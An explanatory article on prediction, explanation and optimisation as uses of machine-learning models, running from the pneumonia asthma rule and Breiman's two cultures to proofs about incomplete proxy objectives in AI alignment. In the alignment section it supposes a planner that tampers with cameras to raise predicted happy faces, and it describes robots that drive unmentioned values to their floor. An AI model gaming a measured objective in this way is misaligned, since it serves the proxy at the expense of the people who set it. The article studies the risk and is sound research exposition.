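# Prediction and understanding as purposes of machine learning models

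## Two purposes for a trained model

A machine learning model is a mathematical function fitted to data. A programmer chooses the function's general form, and a computer adjusts the numbers in it, anywhere from a handful to many billions, until its outputs come close to recorded examples. A bank may want only the outputs, such as a forecast of which borrowers will default, while an economist might study the same model to find out why borrowers default. Statisticians have argued for decades over how far a model that serves one of these purposes, prediction or understanding, also serves the other. The argument now matters to people who work on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people want of them.

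### How a computer fits a model

Fitting a model requires a loss function, which takes the true outcome, y, and the model's prediction, ŷ, and returns a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. For a quantity such as tomorrow's temperature, the usual loss is the squared gap, (y − ŷ)². For a yes-or-no question, it can simply be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Training changes the model's adjustable numbers to reduce the average loss over the examples. A loss function is one kind of objective, which is any quantity that people train or instruct a system to maximize or minimize. Profit, for example, is an objective for a trading program.

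Logistic regression, an old and simple model, shows the mechanics. It estimates the probability p of some event, here the death of a patient, from the formula

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

Each x is a fact about the patient, such as age or history of asthma (1 if the patient has one, 0 if not). Each β is a weight, and the computer picks the weights that make the recorded deaths and survivals most probable. A negative weight on asthma means that, among patients alike in the other recorded facts, those with asthma died less often.

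A model with enough parameters can memorise its training examples, so a low loss on them is little evidence that it will predict new examples well. Researchers therefore hold back part of the data, called the test set, and measure the loss on that.

### One pneumonia model, three uses

In the 1990s a project based at the University of Pittsburgh tried to work out which pneumonia patients could safely be treated at home, which is far cheaper and usually more comfortable for patients with mild cases. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals. They trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. Each record listed 46 findings, such as age, breathing rate and a history of asthma, and showed whether the patient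 had died in hospital. About 11 percent of the patients had.

One method in the project produced readable if-then rules. Two decades later, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reported that one of these rules, oddly, put pneumonia patients with a history of asthma at lower risk of dying than pneumonia patients in general. The pattern in the data was real. Doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia dangerous, so they usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that fewer of them died. *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017) added that people with asthma also tend to seek help sooner. Both explanations are plausible, but they come from outside the data. None of the 46 findings records treatment, and the 2015 paper doesn't say how many asthma patients went to intensive care.

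What the asthma rule is worth depends on what someone wants to do with it.

Predictive use means using a model for its outputs and judging it by how well they match outcomes. Here, the model predicts what will happen to a patient if hospitals carry on as they do now, and it is tested on new patients under the same care. The asthma rule passes this test, and a statistician estimating a hospital's expected deaths would be less accurate without it. The company that assembled the records did so for a similar purpose, mainly to compare death rates between hospitals after allowing for how ill the patients were.

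Optimising use means using a model to choose actions, or to produce results, that score well on an objective. Here the action was to admit a patient or send the patient home, and the aim was to cut admissions without causing more deaths. The asthma rule becomes dangerous in this use, because a hospital that followed it would send asthma patients home as low-risk and so take away the treatment that had made them low-risk. Test-set scores could not have shown this danger, since those patients had all been in hospital too. The proper test is to see what happens once doctors act on the model. Cooper and colleagues asked for careful validation, preferably by randomised trial, before anyone relied on the predictions for home treatment.

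The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which combine their inputs through layers of weights that are hard to interpret. On one data set the network scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The score is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. On the data set of 14,199 patients, the network led by only about 0.02. The team still judged it too risky to try on patients. Caruana and colleagues write that they could have fixed the asthma problem, for instance by removing asthma from the inputs, but they worried about patterns they had not found. For example, pregnant women might also have received prompt treatment, and the network might have learned to treat pregnancy as protective. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but a person could see the negative weight on asthma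 and change it.

Explanatory use means using a model to help people understand how the thing it models works. The test is what people can afterwards explain, foresee or do without the model. A doctor who finds the asthma rule absurd and asks how it could be true discovers that fast, aggressive treatment can bring a high-risk group below the average risk. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a plain-language account of the case, calls this discovery great news for healthcare. But the rule contains only a correlation, so the doctor has to work out the reason for it. Someone who took the rule at face value would conclude that asthma protects the lungs.

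The physical sciences offer a clearer example of explanatory use. Hogg and Villar (2024), in *Is machine learning good or bad for the natural sciences?*, point out that Hubble's discovery of the expanding universe mattered for what it taught people about the age and history of the universe, rather than for letting astronomers predict the redshifts of new galaxies.

So the same trained model can serve all three uses with its parameters unchanged, but a good result in one use is weak evidence of how well it serves the others.

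### A wrong target and wrong assumptions

The pneumonia project was meant to identify patients who would be safe at home, but its records showed who had died in hospital. Death in hospital was used as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, who built the rule-learning system, acknowledged in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995) that any model built from such data assumes that groups of patients who rarely die in hospital would not die more often at home. Their target also left out lasting illness and the return to normal life.

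An objective is misspecified when it differs from what the people who set it want. The same study contains a second, simpler example in its choice of loss. Ambrosino and colleagues first counted every mistake equally, which amounts to rewarding accuracy. The resulting rules classified 89.9 percent of the test patients correctly, but they did so by labelling nearly everyone low-risk, including 422 of the 451 patients who died. The researchers then raised the penalty for labelling patients who died as low-risk. When it was thirty times the penalty for the opposite mistake, the rules labelled 35 percent of patients low-risk, and about 1 percent of those died, roughly the level that the project's clinicians were prepared to accept. This model was more useful, even though its accuracy was much lower, at 44.6 percent.

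Reweighting the mistakes could not have cured the asthma rule. Every penalty in that scheme still refers to deaths among patients in hospital.

A misspecified model has a different fault, which is that it makes false assumptions about how the data arise. Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* defines a model as well specified if some setting of its parameters reproduces the true distribution of outcomes for given inputs, and misspecified otherwise. Suppose a pneumonia model assumes that each extra year of age adds the same amount to the risk score. Caruana and colleagues found that the risk hardly changes between 18 and 50, climbs slowly until about 66, then climbs fast until about 90. No weight can make a straight line fit that curve, however many patients the records hold.

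A better model can fix this second fault, and Caruana's team built one. They replaced the straight lines with curves that the computer learns from the data, and added terms for pairs of findings, such as age together with cancer. The score rose from 0.843 for logistic regression to 0.857, the best of the methods they tried. But the new model still predicted deaths in hospital, and the asthma term still lowered the estimated risk. A history of chest pain and chronic lung disease also appeared to protect patients, which made those two terms suspect as well.

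People can disagree about which fault a model has. Someone who reads the fitted model as a description of risk at home has made a false assumption about how the data arose, and could fairly call the model misspecified for that purpose, while someone who reads it as a description of hospital deaths has a good model but the wrong target. Asking what would fix the problem helps to tell the two faults apart, since more flexible curves fix the age problem but not the asthma problem.

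The doctors needed to know the risk each patient would have faced at home, which nobody can observe for a patient who was admitted. A quantity that must be inferred because no one observes it is called a latent variable; other examples are hidden causes, abilities and preferences. Better data can narrow the gap between what is recorded and what doctors need to know. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) used data on 2,287 patients, some treated in hospital and some outside it. It widened the target from death to "dire outcomes", which included severe complications and admission to intensive care for respiratory failure. An asthma patient who nearly died but was saved in intensive care would now count as having had a dire outcome. But each patient had still received only one course of treatment, which doctors had chosen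 with the patient's condition in mind.

Some models have latent variables built into them. One model in the 2005 study sorted patients into hidden groups, and the computer chose the number and make-up of the groups to fit the data. These groups may correspond to real kinds of illness, or they may only make the arithmetic easier. Steinhardt points out that an economist can label a hidden term in a model a consumer's "utility function", meaning what the consumer values, but the label doesn't make the term represent those values.

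### Breiman's two cultures

The statistician Leo Breiman gave the best-known statement of the divide in *Statistical Modeling* (2001). He pictured nature as a black box that takes in x and puts out y. He wrote that analysts have two goals, to predict the y that will follow a new x and to get information about how nature connects the two. He then described two cultures of statisticians pursuing those goals.

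Members of the data modelling culture assume a process that produces the outputs from the inputs, for example that y is a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise. They estimate the weights, check that the model fits acceptably, and draw their conclusions from the weights. Members of the algorithmic modelling culture treat the process as unknown, search for any function that predicts well, and judge it on test data. Breiman guessed that 98 percent of statisticians belonged to the first culture and 2 percent to the second, which was his own. Bradley Efron of Stanford replied that the prediction culture around him was much larger.

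Breiman complained that conclusions from a data model describe the model's mechanism, and are wrong about nature when the model imitates it badly. He recalled a study in which a statistician fitted a linear regression of faculty pay on gender and 25 measures of academic performance, and found a significant coefficient on gender. People accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination, and hardly anyone asked whether a linear model suited the data.

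Breiman wanted information as well as accurate predictions, though readers sometimes think he cared only about prediction. He thought accuracy was the safest way to get information: "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why." His demonstration used 155 hepatitis patients and 19 measurements. Logistic regression misclassified 17.4 percent of held-out patients, hardly better than the 20.6 percent from predicting that everyone survives. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, misclassified 12.3 percent. Breiman then scrambled one measurement at a time and measured how much the forest's error rate rose. Two measurements had the largest effect, and either one alone gave an error rate of 14.3 percent. The standard interpretation of the logistic regression had identified two others as important. The demonstration is small, with only 32 deaths in the data,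 but it shows that a model can be hard to interpret and still provide information.

In a reply published with the article, David Cox of Oxford accepted that a black box may be best when the future resembles the data, as in short-term flood forecasting. But he objected that much prediction concerns conditions quite different from those behind the data, such as the effect on cancer rates of cutting medical X-rays by a tenth. Such predictions, he argued, become more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. Sending asthma patients home also changes the conditions behind the data. Efron added in his own reply that prediction alone is only occasionally enough. The post office can use any method that reads addresses correctly, but most surveys ultimately aim to identify causes. *To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) later traced the difference between explaining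 and predicting through each step of building a model.

Breiman's advice to predict first therefore works better for some kinds of information than for others. A highly accurate model of the pneumonia records reveals what is in those records, but its accuracy on them cannot establish whether it reveals anything about pneumonia in untreated patients.

### Why alignment researchers took it up

Alignment researchers worry mostly about optimising use. The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave the classic statement of this worry in 1960, and *You Are What You Eat* (2025) takes it as the statement of the alignment problem: people who hand a task to a machine that they cannot easily interrupt need to be certain that the goal they gave it is "the purpose which we really desire." The Pittsburgh team could say what they wanted, which was for patients to recover safely at home, but nobody can list everything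 they want from a system that acts across many areas of life. Suppose a planner picks whichever action a model predicts will put the most happy faces on camera. It may pick an action that tampers with the cameras, because the model correctly predicts that this will put the most happy faces on camera.

One response is reward inference, also called inverse reinforcement learning, in which the system infers the objective from a person's behaviour, for example by watching an expert driver. But what the person wants is a latent variable, which the system can't observe directly. Steinhardt warns that a model can predict the driver's actions well and still be wrong about what the driver values, especially if its assumptions about people are false.

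Another response is to rely more on using models for explanation. Interpretability methods aim to find out what a trained model has learned and how it reaches its outputs. Some researchers would use them for microscope AI, in which people study what a predictive model has learned instead of acting on its outputs. The asthma rule offers modest support for this approach, because a person who read the rule caught an error that the test data could not show. It was also an unusually easy case, since the rule was one line long and any doctor could see that something was wrong.

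## Why the best predictor need not describe the world

The asthma rule was dangerous because acting on it would have changed the conditions that produced the hospital records. But even when conditions stay the same, the model with the smallest prediction error need not be the one closest to the truth. Statisticians have shown that a model omitting a real influence on the outcome can predict new cases from the same source better than a model that includes it.

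### How a false model can predict better

Suppose an outcome Y equals some true function f(x) plus random noise. A researcher fits a model, f̂, to a sample of n cases and uses it to predict a new one. Another sample would have produced a slightly different f̂, so the expected error is an average over all the samples the researcher might have drawn. Shmueli starts from a standard formula that splits the expected squared error into noise, squared bias and estimation variance, in that order:

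E[(Y − f̂(x))²] = Var(Y) + (E[f̂(x)] − f(x))² + Var(f̂(x))

Noise is the error that would remain even if the researcher knew f exactly. Bias is the gap between the truth and the average prediction across samples, and it arises when the model has the wrong form. Estimation variance is how much the prediction changes from one sample to the next.

The formula comes from splitting the error Y − f̂(x) into three gaps: from the outcome to f(x), from f(x) to the average prediction, and from the average prediction to the actual one. Squaring their sum gives the three terms above plus cross-products. The cross-products average to zero because the noise in a new case is independent of the old sample and deviations from an average cancel out.

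Explaining the outcome requires low bias, because bias distorts the estimate of f. If the goal is only to predict, some bias is acceptable when it reduces the error from variance by more, since only the total error needs to be low.

Suppose the true relationship is y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + noise, where the noise has variance 1 and β₂ is 0.1. The two x's are uncorrelated and standardised to mean 0 and variance 1. One researcher estimates both weights. Another leaves out x₂ and so uses a false model. Leaving out x₂ causes an error of 0.1 × x₂ in each prediction, which adds 0.01 to the average squared error however large the sample is. Estimating its weight instead adds a variance of 1/n, where n is the sample size. Estimating the weight on x₁ adds another 1/n for both researchers.

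| Sample size | Expected error with x₂ (1 + 2/n) | Expected error without x₂ (1 + 0.01 + 1/n) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.040 | 1.030 |
| 100 | 1.020 | 1.020 |
| 200 | 1.010 | 1.015 |

The false model predicts better with 50 cases, and the true one predicts better with 200. At 50 cases the estimate of β₂ has a standard error of about 0.14, which is larger than β₂, and it has the wrong sign in roughly one sample in four. Setting the weight to zero therefore produces a smaller error on average than estimating it, even though its true value is not zero.

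Shmueli reports a general version of this result. Leaving out q variables improves prediction when

qσ² > β₂′X₂′(I − H₁)X₂β₂

Here σ² is the noise variance, X₂ holds the recorded values of the left-out variables, β₂ holds their true weights, and I − H₁ removes the part of X₂ that the remaining variables can reproduce. In the example the condition is 1 > 0.01n, so the break-even point is 100 cases. False models therefore do best when data are noisy and scarce, when the missing effects are small, and when the variables are strongly correlated. If x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9, the break-even point would rise to about 526 cases. But the weight on x₁ would then include 0.09 that is due to x₂, so anyone reading the weights would attribute part of x₂'s effect to x₁.

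The differences in the table are at most 1 percent of the error, so a forecaster could use either model. But the choice matters to someone deciding whether to change x₂, because the model without x₂ implies that changing it would have no effect.

This problem shrinks as data accumulate, because the variance falls towards zero while the bias stays the same. Very large models can also avoid the usual trade-off between the two. Del Giudice (2024), in *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy*, describes how estimation variance grows as a model gains parameters, until it has as many parameters as training cases, and can then fall again. Statisticians call the resulting pattern in total error "double descent". A neural network can therefore have both low bias and low variance, though its structure is usually too complicated for anyone to understand. Large datasets and large networks can mostly solve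 the problem of small samples, but small samples are not the only reason the best predictor may fail to describe the world.

### Equal accuracy, different explanations

Often, many models predict an outcome about equally well but differ in which variables matter and how. Breiman called this problem the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same events.

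A model that predicts well can still misdescribe the world, often because variables are correlated. Suppose y equals x₁ plus noise, x₁ and the noise each have variance 1, and x₂ has a correlation of 0.99 with x₁. A model that uses only x₂ has an expected squared error of about 1.02, against 1.00 for the true model, and it takes a large sample to tell the two apart. But if y measures a patient's health, a drug that lowers x₂ without changing x₁ would not help the patient.

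Near-ties of this kind are common. Del Giudice cites a comparison by Fernández-Delgado and colleagues (2014) of 179 classifiers, which are models that sort cases into categories, on 121 data sets. On the vast majority of the data sets, dozens of classifiers performed equally or almost equally well. Even a single method can be unstable, because many methods discard redundant variables, and a slight change in the data may determine whether they keep x₁ or x₂.

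The "prediction-explanation fallacy" is Del Giudice's name for treating models built to predict as explanations without considering these trade-offs. His main examples come from attempts to tell men's brains from women's on scans. Luo and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on the shape of the cortex, reached 97 percent accuracy, and presented the regions with the largest weights as the main differences between the sexes. Their method assumed sparsity, so it set most weights to zero. That assumption often improves prediction even when it is false, for the same reason that dropping x₂ did at 50 cases. The method would probably have picked out a few scattered regions even if the real differences were spread across many.

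Researchers can also read too much into disagreement between models. Sanchis-Segura and colleagues (2021) trained five kinds of classifier on the same brain volumes. The classifiers were 86 to 90 percent accurate but relied on different regions, and the team concluded that universal male and female "brain types" do not seem to exist. Del Giudice replies that this doesn't follow, since classifiers may pick different regions even when a stable difference exists. The team also ranked the regions indirectly, by training other models to imitate each classifier, and those models could themselves have been unstable. He makes the same objection to Barrett (2017), who argued against distinct brain signatures for emotions partly because the patterns that identified emotions in one study did not replicate in others. Del Giudice doesn't claim that either conclusion is false, only that this evidence doesn't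 establish it. He chose his cases as illustrations, so they don't show how common the mistake is.

A study can use one analysis to predict and another to describe. Anderson and colleagues (2019) classified brains by sex with 93 percent accuracy, but described the differences between the sexes with a separate analysis. Sepehrband and colleagues (2018) compared a predictive model with a simpler descriptive one. Some regions helped the predictive model but showed no significant sex difference in the descriptive model. Del Giudice considers these regions good candidates for further study, because the predictive model may have captured interactions that the descriptive model could not represent.

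Hofman and colleagues made the opposite demand in 2021, arguing that researchers should also test their explanations by prediction. Shmueli and a colleague had already shown that such tests were neglected. They searched 1,072 papers from two leading information-systems journals and found 52 empirical papers that made predictive claims, of which only seven built or tested predictive models properly. Shmueli recommends that researchers report both how well a model explains and how well it predicts, and suggests using the most accurate predictor as a benchmark. The gap between a theory's accuracy and that of the best black box indicates how much a better theory could still capture in those data.

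The demands for prediction and understanding are compatible. A failed prediction counts against a theory, but a successful one supports it only weakly when rival theories would have predicted the same thing.

### Hidden quantities in a false model

In the cases so far, the true weights existed but were hard to find. Steinhardt's essay deals with a worse case, in which the model is misspecified and the quantity a researcher wants from it may have no true value.

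Steinhardt pictures a straight line fitted to data that follow a curve. For example, the curve might be y = x², with no noise and unlimited data. If the x's are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best-fitting line has a slope of 1 and accounts for about 94 percent of the variation in y. If they are spread between 2 and 3, the best line has a slope of 5 and accounts for an even larger share. If they run from −1 to 0, the slope is −1. Each line predicts well in the range its data came from, so a test set from the same range would not reveal a problem. But a researcher who treats the slope as the effect of x on y will get 1, 5 or −1, depending on the range of the data. At x = 3, the line fitted between 0 and 1 predicts about 2.8, when the true value is 9.

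This is different from overfitting, in which a model captures noise because it has too little data. More data from the same range would only make the estimate of the slope more precise, and the slope would still depend on the range as much as on the relationship.

Economists face the same problem with models that impose more conditions on the data than they have unknowns to estimate (Andrews, Chen and Tecchio, 2025, *The purpose of an estimator is what it does*). When such a model is false, no set of values satisfies every condition, so the estimates depend on how much weight the researcher gives each one. Two estimators that weight the conditions differently then estimate different quantities, whereas in a true model they would estimate the same quantity with different precision. Andrews and colleagues call misspecification the norm, and found little formal testing for it in recent *American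 Economic Review* articles that use such models.

Some hidden quantities do have a true value, such as how much a shopper wants a cold drink. Steinhardt's example is a model that infers what shoppers want from what they buy, using data that omit the weather. Suppose, for illustration, that a shopper chooses a cold drink over a hot one 90 percent of the time on warm days and 10 percent of the time on cool days, and that half the days are warm. Over the year the shopper buys cold drinks half the time, so a model without temperature predicts a 50 percent chance every day, even in a heatwave. In a standard model of choice, the strength of a preference is log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the chance of choosing the cold drink. The model therefore infers a preference of 0, which means indifference. The true value is about 2.2 on warm days and −2.2 on cool ones, so the shopper is never indifferent.

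If school holidays mostly fall in warm weather, a model that includes them may also wrongly treat them as a cause of demand for cold drinks. Steinhardt gives timber auctions as a case where such mistakes matter more, because anyone redesigning an auction has to know what the timber is worth to the bidders, not just what they bid under the old rules. The same problem can arise in reward inference.

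Steinhardt proposes judging an inferred quantity by whether it supports good predictions across many different situations, including ones that have not happened. The straight line would fail this test outside its range, and the drinks model would fail it on a hot day. He admits it is unclear how to train a model to pass, since nobody observes the situations that did not happen.

Readers raised two objections that help to mark the essay's limits. One argued that a capable system would try curves other than a straight line and settle on the quadratic. That works if the data are clean enough to show the bend, but in the drinks example no choice of curve will recover a temperature that nobody recorded. Another reader pointed out that a correlation can hold across many situations without being causal. Siblings' eye colours are correlated almost everywhere, but changing one sibling's would not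 change the other's. The test therefore has to include situations in which someone intervenes.

A later essay, *Natural Latents*, states part of the problem mathematically. It considers two agents that make the same predictions using different hidden variables, and asks under what conditions one agent can guarantee that its hidden variables are a function of the other's.

### When more data cannot help

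A model can have no visible fault and still not reveal the mechanism that produced the data. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, argues that this is usual when scientists work from proxies such as symptoms, traits or digital traces, because many different processes could have produced the same records. Whereas the Rashomon effect concerns rival ways of predicting an outcome from the measurements, McCormick is concerned with rival explanations of how the measurements arose, which would remain even if everyone agreed on a perfect predictor.

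McCormick's example is Gregor Mendel's work on peas. Mendel crossed plants that had round yellow seeds with plants that had wrinkled green ones, then bred the offspring with each other. The next generation contained round yellow, round green, wrinkled yellow and wrinkled green seeds in the ratio 9:3:3:1. Mendel explained the ratio by hereditary factors that parents pass on separately. McCormick compares this with a deliberately silly alternative in which nature tosses two weighted coins for every seed, one for shape and one for colour, each with a 3/4 chance of giving the more common trait. The chance of round and yellow is then 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16, and the other three chances also match Mendel's ratio, so no number of seeds from this generation could distinguish the two theories.

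A different cross distinguishes Mendel's theory from the coins. If a breeder crosses one of the first-generation hybrids with a wrinkled green plant, Mendel's theory predicts equal numbers of all four types, while the coins still give 9:3:3:1. To run this test, the breeder needs seeds from the new cross and a record of which seeds came from it.

McCormick also trained small neural networks on simulated peas, 60 with data from the original cross only and 60 with labelled data from several crosses. He used them to predict the results of the hybrid-by-wrinkled-green cross. Among the networks whose test scores were close to the best, he measured how far each one's predictions were from its group's average, summed over the four seed types. This distance averaged 0.095 without the extra crosses and 0.029 with them. The result is modest, because only the second group had trained on the cross it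 had to predict. Networks can also agree with each other and be wrong, so the coin example supports the argument better.

Suppose two mechanisms produce identical data but imply different answers to some question, such as what a treatment would do. A procedure that uses only the data will give each answer with the same probability whichever mechanism is real. If it gives the first answer with probability p, it is wrong with probability at least p when the second mechanism is real, and at least 1 − p when the first is. So under one of the mechanisms it is wrong at least half the time, however much data of the same kind it uses.

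Nineteenth-century doctors who blamed epidemics on bad air had plenty of predictive evidence, since foul smells, damp and sewage did go with disease, and sanitary reforms often improved health. Germ theory explained the same pattern, so to tell the two theories apart, scientists needed new kinds of evidence, such as comparisons of households with different water supplies and microbes grown in laboratories.

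McCormick accepts that preferring the simplest explanation often works, but he counts it as an assumption, which researchers should state along with the alternatives it rules out. He also accepts that partial evidence is useful if people label it as partial. He particularly worries that language models can turn a set of possible mechanisms into one fluent story, though he leaves it to future tests to measure how often they do so.

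### Does opacity prevent understanding?

The false models in these examples were simple enough for anyone to read, so being able to read a model is not enough to understand the world. Philosophers disagree over whether it is necessary.

Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that opacity is not the main obstacle to understanding. She starts with the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregated neighbourhoods. Two kinds of counter sit on a checkerboard, and any counter with more than 70 percent of its neighbours of the other kind moves to the nearest free square. After enough moves the board is segregated, which suggests that fairly mild preferences could divide a city. Nobody could find out whether they had divided any real city by studying the program more closely. That required surveys and other evidence from real cities, which arrived years later and gave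 the idea limited support. Sullivan calls a shortage of such evidence "link uncertainty".

Sullivan then compares three neural networks she considers equally opaque. One identifies skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already know a great deal about how the look of a mole relates to cancer, so she thinks this network can add to their understanding. Another, called Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records. It did surprisingly badly on diabetes without complications. Its builders suspected that the frequency of tests was uninformative because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups. The network's predictions had apparently depended partly on doctors' decisions to order tests, much as the asthma rule reflected their decisions about treatment. Sullivan concludes that Deep Patient points to possible causes of disease that researchers would still have to check.

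The last network predicted sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five photographs of each person, it scored 91 percent at telling gay men from straight men and 83 percent for women. Its builders took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth shape both faces and orientation. But the network also used grooming and the conventions of dating photographs, which have nothing to do with those hormones. Sullivan thinks the network explains nothing about the origins of orientation.

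The comparison gives good reason to think that outside evidence matters. It can't show that opacity doesn't matter, because opacity is the same in all three cases. The analogy with Schelling is also imperfect, because nobody can state the cancer network's rule in a sentence, as anyone can with his.

The two problems are also hard to keep apart. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, describes "shortcuts", in which a network reaches high accuracy through features unrelated to the disease, such as non-medical information left in a scan. Doctors' knowledge of moles supports the cancer network only if the network relies on the mole, and someone has to look at how the network works to find out whether it does. Sullivan accepts a version of this point. She says that researchers need some high-level knowledge of what a network uses, for instance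 to catch one that tells wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. She and her critics therefore disagree partly about how much detail is enough. In *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022), she adds that a greater risk from error calls for more transparency inside the model as well as stronger evidence outside it.

Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks Sullivan misdescribes what is missing. Schelling invented his rule and then had to look for evidence that it applied to real cities. A network learns its patterns from real data, so in that sense it is already linked to the world. But nobody knows the causal mechanism behind the patterns, and Jensen calls this "mechanism uncertainty". She compares machine learning models to phenomenological models, which describe a regularity without giving its cause. *Machine Learning and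 Theory-Ladenness* (2026) makes the same comparison and argues that people build such models with little regard for the theories of the field they apply them to. Jensen's description fits the asthma rule, because the doctors had to supply its mechanism.

The dispute is partly about what "understanding" means. The philosopher Henk de Regt's test is whether scientists can see roughly what a theory implies without doing the exact calculation. Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction Versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, applies this test to models of how brain cells respond. With a simple linear model of a cell in the visual system, a scientist can tell in advance that more light in a certain area will produce a stronger response. Neural networks predict such responses much more accurately, but give the scientist no comparable sense of what will happen. By this test, opacity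 prevents understanding almost by definition, and a simple model that is partly false can give more understanding than an accurate one. Chirimuuta accepts the second consequence.

Under other definitions of understanding, a network could help people understand something even if nobody can follow its calculations. In *Understanding biology in the age of artificial intelligence*, Lawrence, El-Shazly and colleagues discuss a definition under which people understand something better when they can reproduce more information about it while having to remember less. A network that compresses a huge data set into a picture could help with that.

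*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) argues that a model has little or no scientific value if nobody can even partly understand it, check it or relate it to earlier knowledge. But it accepts a black box that imitates a slow simulation, provided the black box reproduces the simulation's results. The simulation already contains the physics, and researchers can check the imitation against it. A network trained directly on observations has no such simulation, so its users have to find the physics some other way.

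## Objectives that leave out part of what people want

The straight line and the drinks model went wrong because they rested on false assumptions about the world, but a system with a perfect model of the world can still do harm if its objective leaves out something people value. Economists see a similar problem in contracts, which cannot cover everything that might happen. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares the designer of an AI system to someone drafting a contract, because both have to turn what they want into rules for another party to follow, and those rules leave gaps.

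### What happens to the attributes nobody mentioned

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned this worry into a theorem. Their model describes the world by L attributes, each with a minimum value. A person's utility, U, measures how good a state of the world is for them, and it rises whenever any attribute rises. A cost function, C, also rises with every attribute, and because resources are limited, only states with C ≤ 0 are possible. A robot changes the world step by step to maximise a proxy utility that depends on only J of the attributes, where J < L.

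Their first result is a proof that if this process converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the robot could raise its score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, so it would not have finished optimising.

Suppose a person values two things, a and b, with utility √a + √b, and has ten units of resources to divide between them, so a + b = 10. Because of the square roots, each extra unit of either one adds less utility than the one before. The robot's proxy objective includes only a.

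| a (the proxy) | b | True utility, √a + √b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

A robot that starts from an even split lowers utility from 4.47 to 3.16. One that starts at a = 1 raises utility at first, so anyone who watched only the first half of its work would conclude that the proxy was good. The last step does the most damage, adding 0.16 to utility through a and subtracting 1 through b.

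The amount of harm depends on the floors. If some rule kept b at 4 or more, the robot would stop at a = 6, where utility is 4.45. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the condition under which the harm can be unlimited. The condition, called compactness, is that for every level of utility u, the set of states that are within the resource limit and at least as good as u, ignoring the floors, is closed and bounded. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction either exceeds the resource limit or makes the world worse than u. The condition holds exactly when, for every incomplete proxy and every u, however low, a low enough floor on an omitted attribute guarantees that optimisation eventually lowers utility to u or below.

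The square-root example does not meet this condition, because its utility cannot fall below zero. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example that does. Utility is x + y, the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the robot maximises x. Because x can never exceed 4.32, however low y goes, the robot keeps lowering y for smaller and smaller gains in x. Utility ends at about 4.25 if y cannot fall below 0, and at about −5.7 if y can fall to −10.

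Neth uses this example to criticise the theorem. When the floor is 0, a person who starts at x = y = 2, with a utility of 4, ends up slightly better off, even though the condition holds. So the condition alone does not show that a proxy will do harm. The condition also excludes every utility function with a lower limit, although the square-root example shows that people with such utilities can lose too.

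Neth proposes a different condition, "Actual Balance". It holds when some omitted attribute is now above its floor, and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present one. Since optimisation drives omitted attributes to their floors, it must then leave the person worse off. The square-root example meets this condition from any starting point on the line a + b = 10 where both attributes are above zero, because (√a + √b)² = 10 + 2√(ab), which is more than 10 unless a or b is zero. The condition assumes much of what it is meant to prove, but people can check it against a real case by asking whether any gain on the proxy could make up for losing the omitted attribute entirely.

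All these results describe the outcome if optimisation continues for long enough. They don't show how soon utility starts to fall, or whether a given real system optimises hard enough to reach that outcome.

### Objectives that mention everything

Including every attribute in the objective would not remove the danger, because the objective could still weight them wrongly. If the robot in the square-root example maximised 2a + b, its objective would include both attributes, but it would still end at a = 10 and b = 0. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove a general version for worlds with limited attributes. Suppose people value some state at only η, and no attribute can rise from that state unless another falls. Then there is a proxy that rises with every attribute and still drives the world to an outcome no better than η. Their example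 is a restaurant system whose objective rewards both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but which may give up satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

Testing a system's values before using it may not catch such errors. Cross and colleagues imagine a railway junction with two switches, which can be set in four ways. People value the four settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last makes two trains crash. A system could match people's values for the first three settings but value the crash at 1.0. It would pass any test that allowed disagreement on a quarter of the settings, and then choose the crash. In a world that varies continuously, no such test is strict enough unless it requires perfect agreement, because a system's values could match people's everywhere except in a tiny region around the worst outcome.

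These proofs show that disastrous proxies exist, but they don't show that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe the proxy in their continuous proof as not particularly natural. Estimating the risk would require knowing which values training tends to produce.

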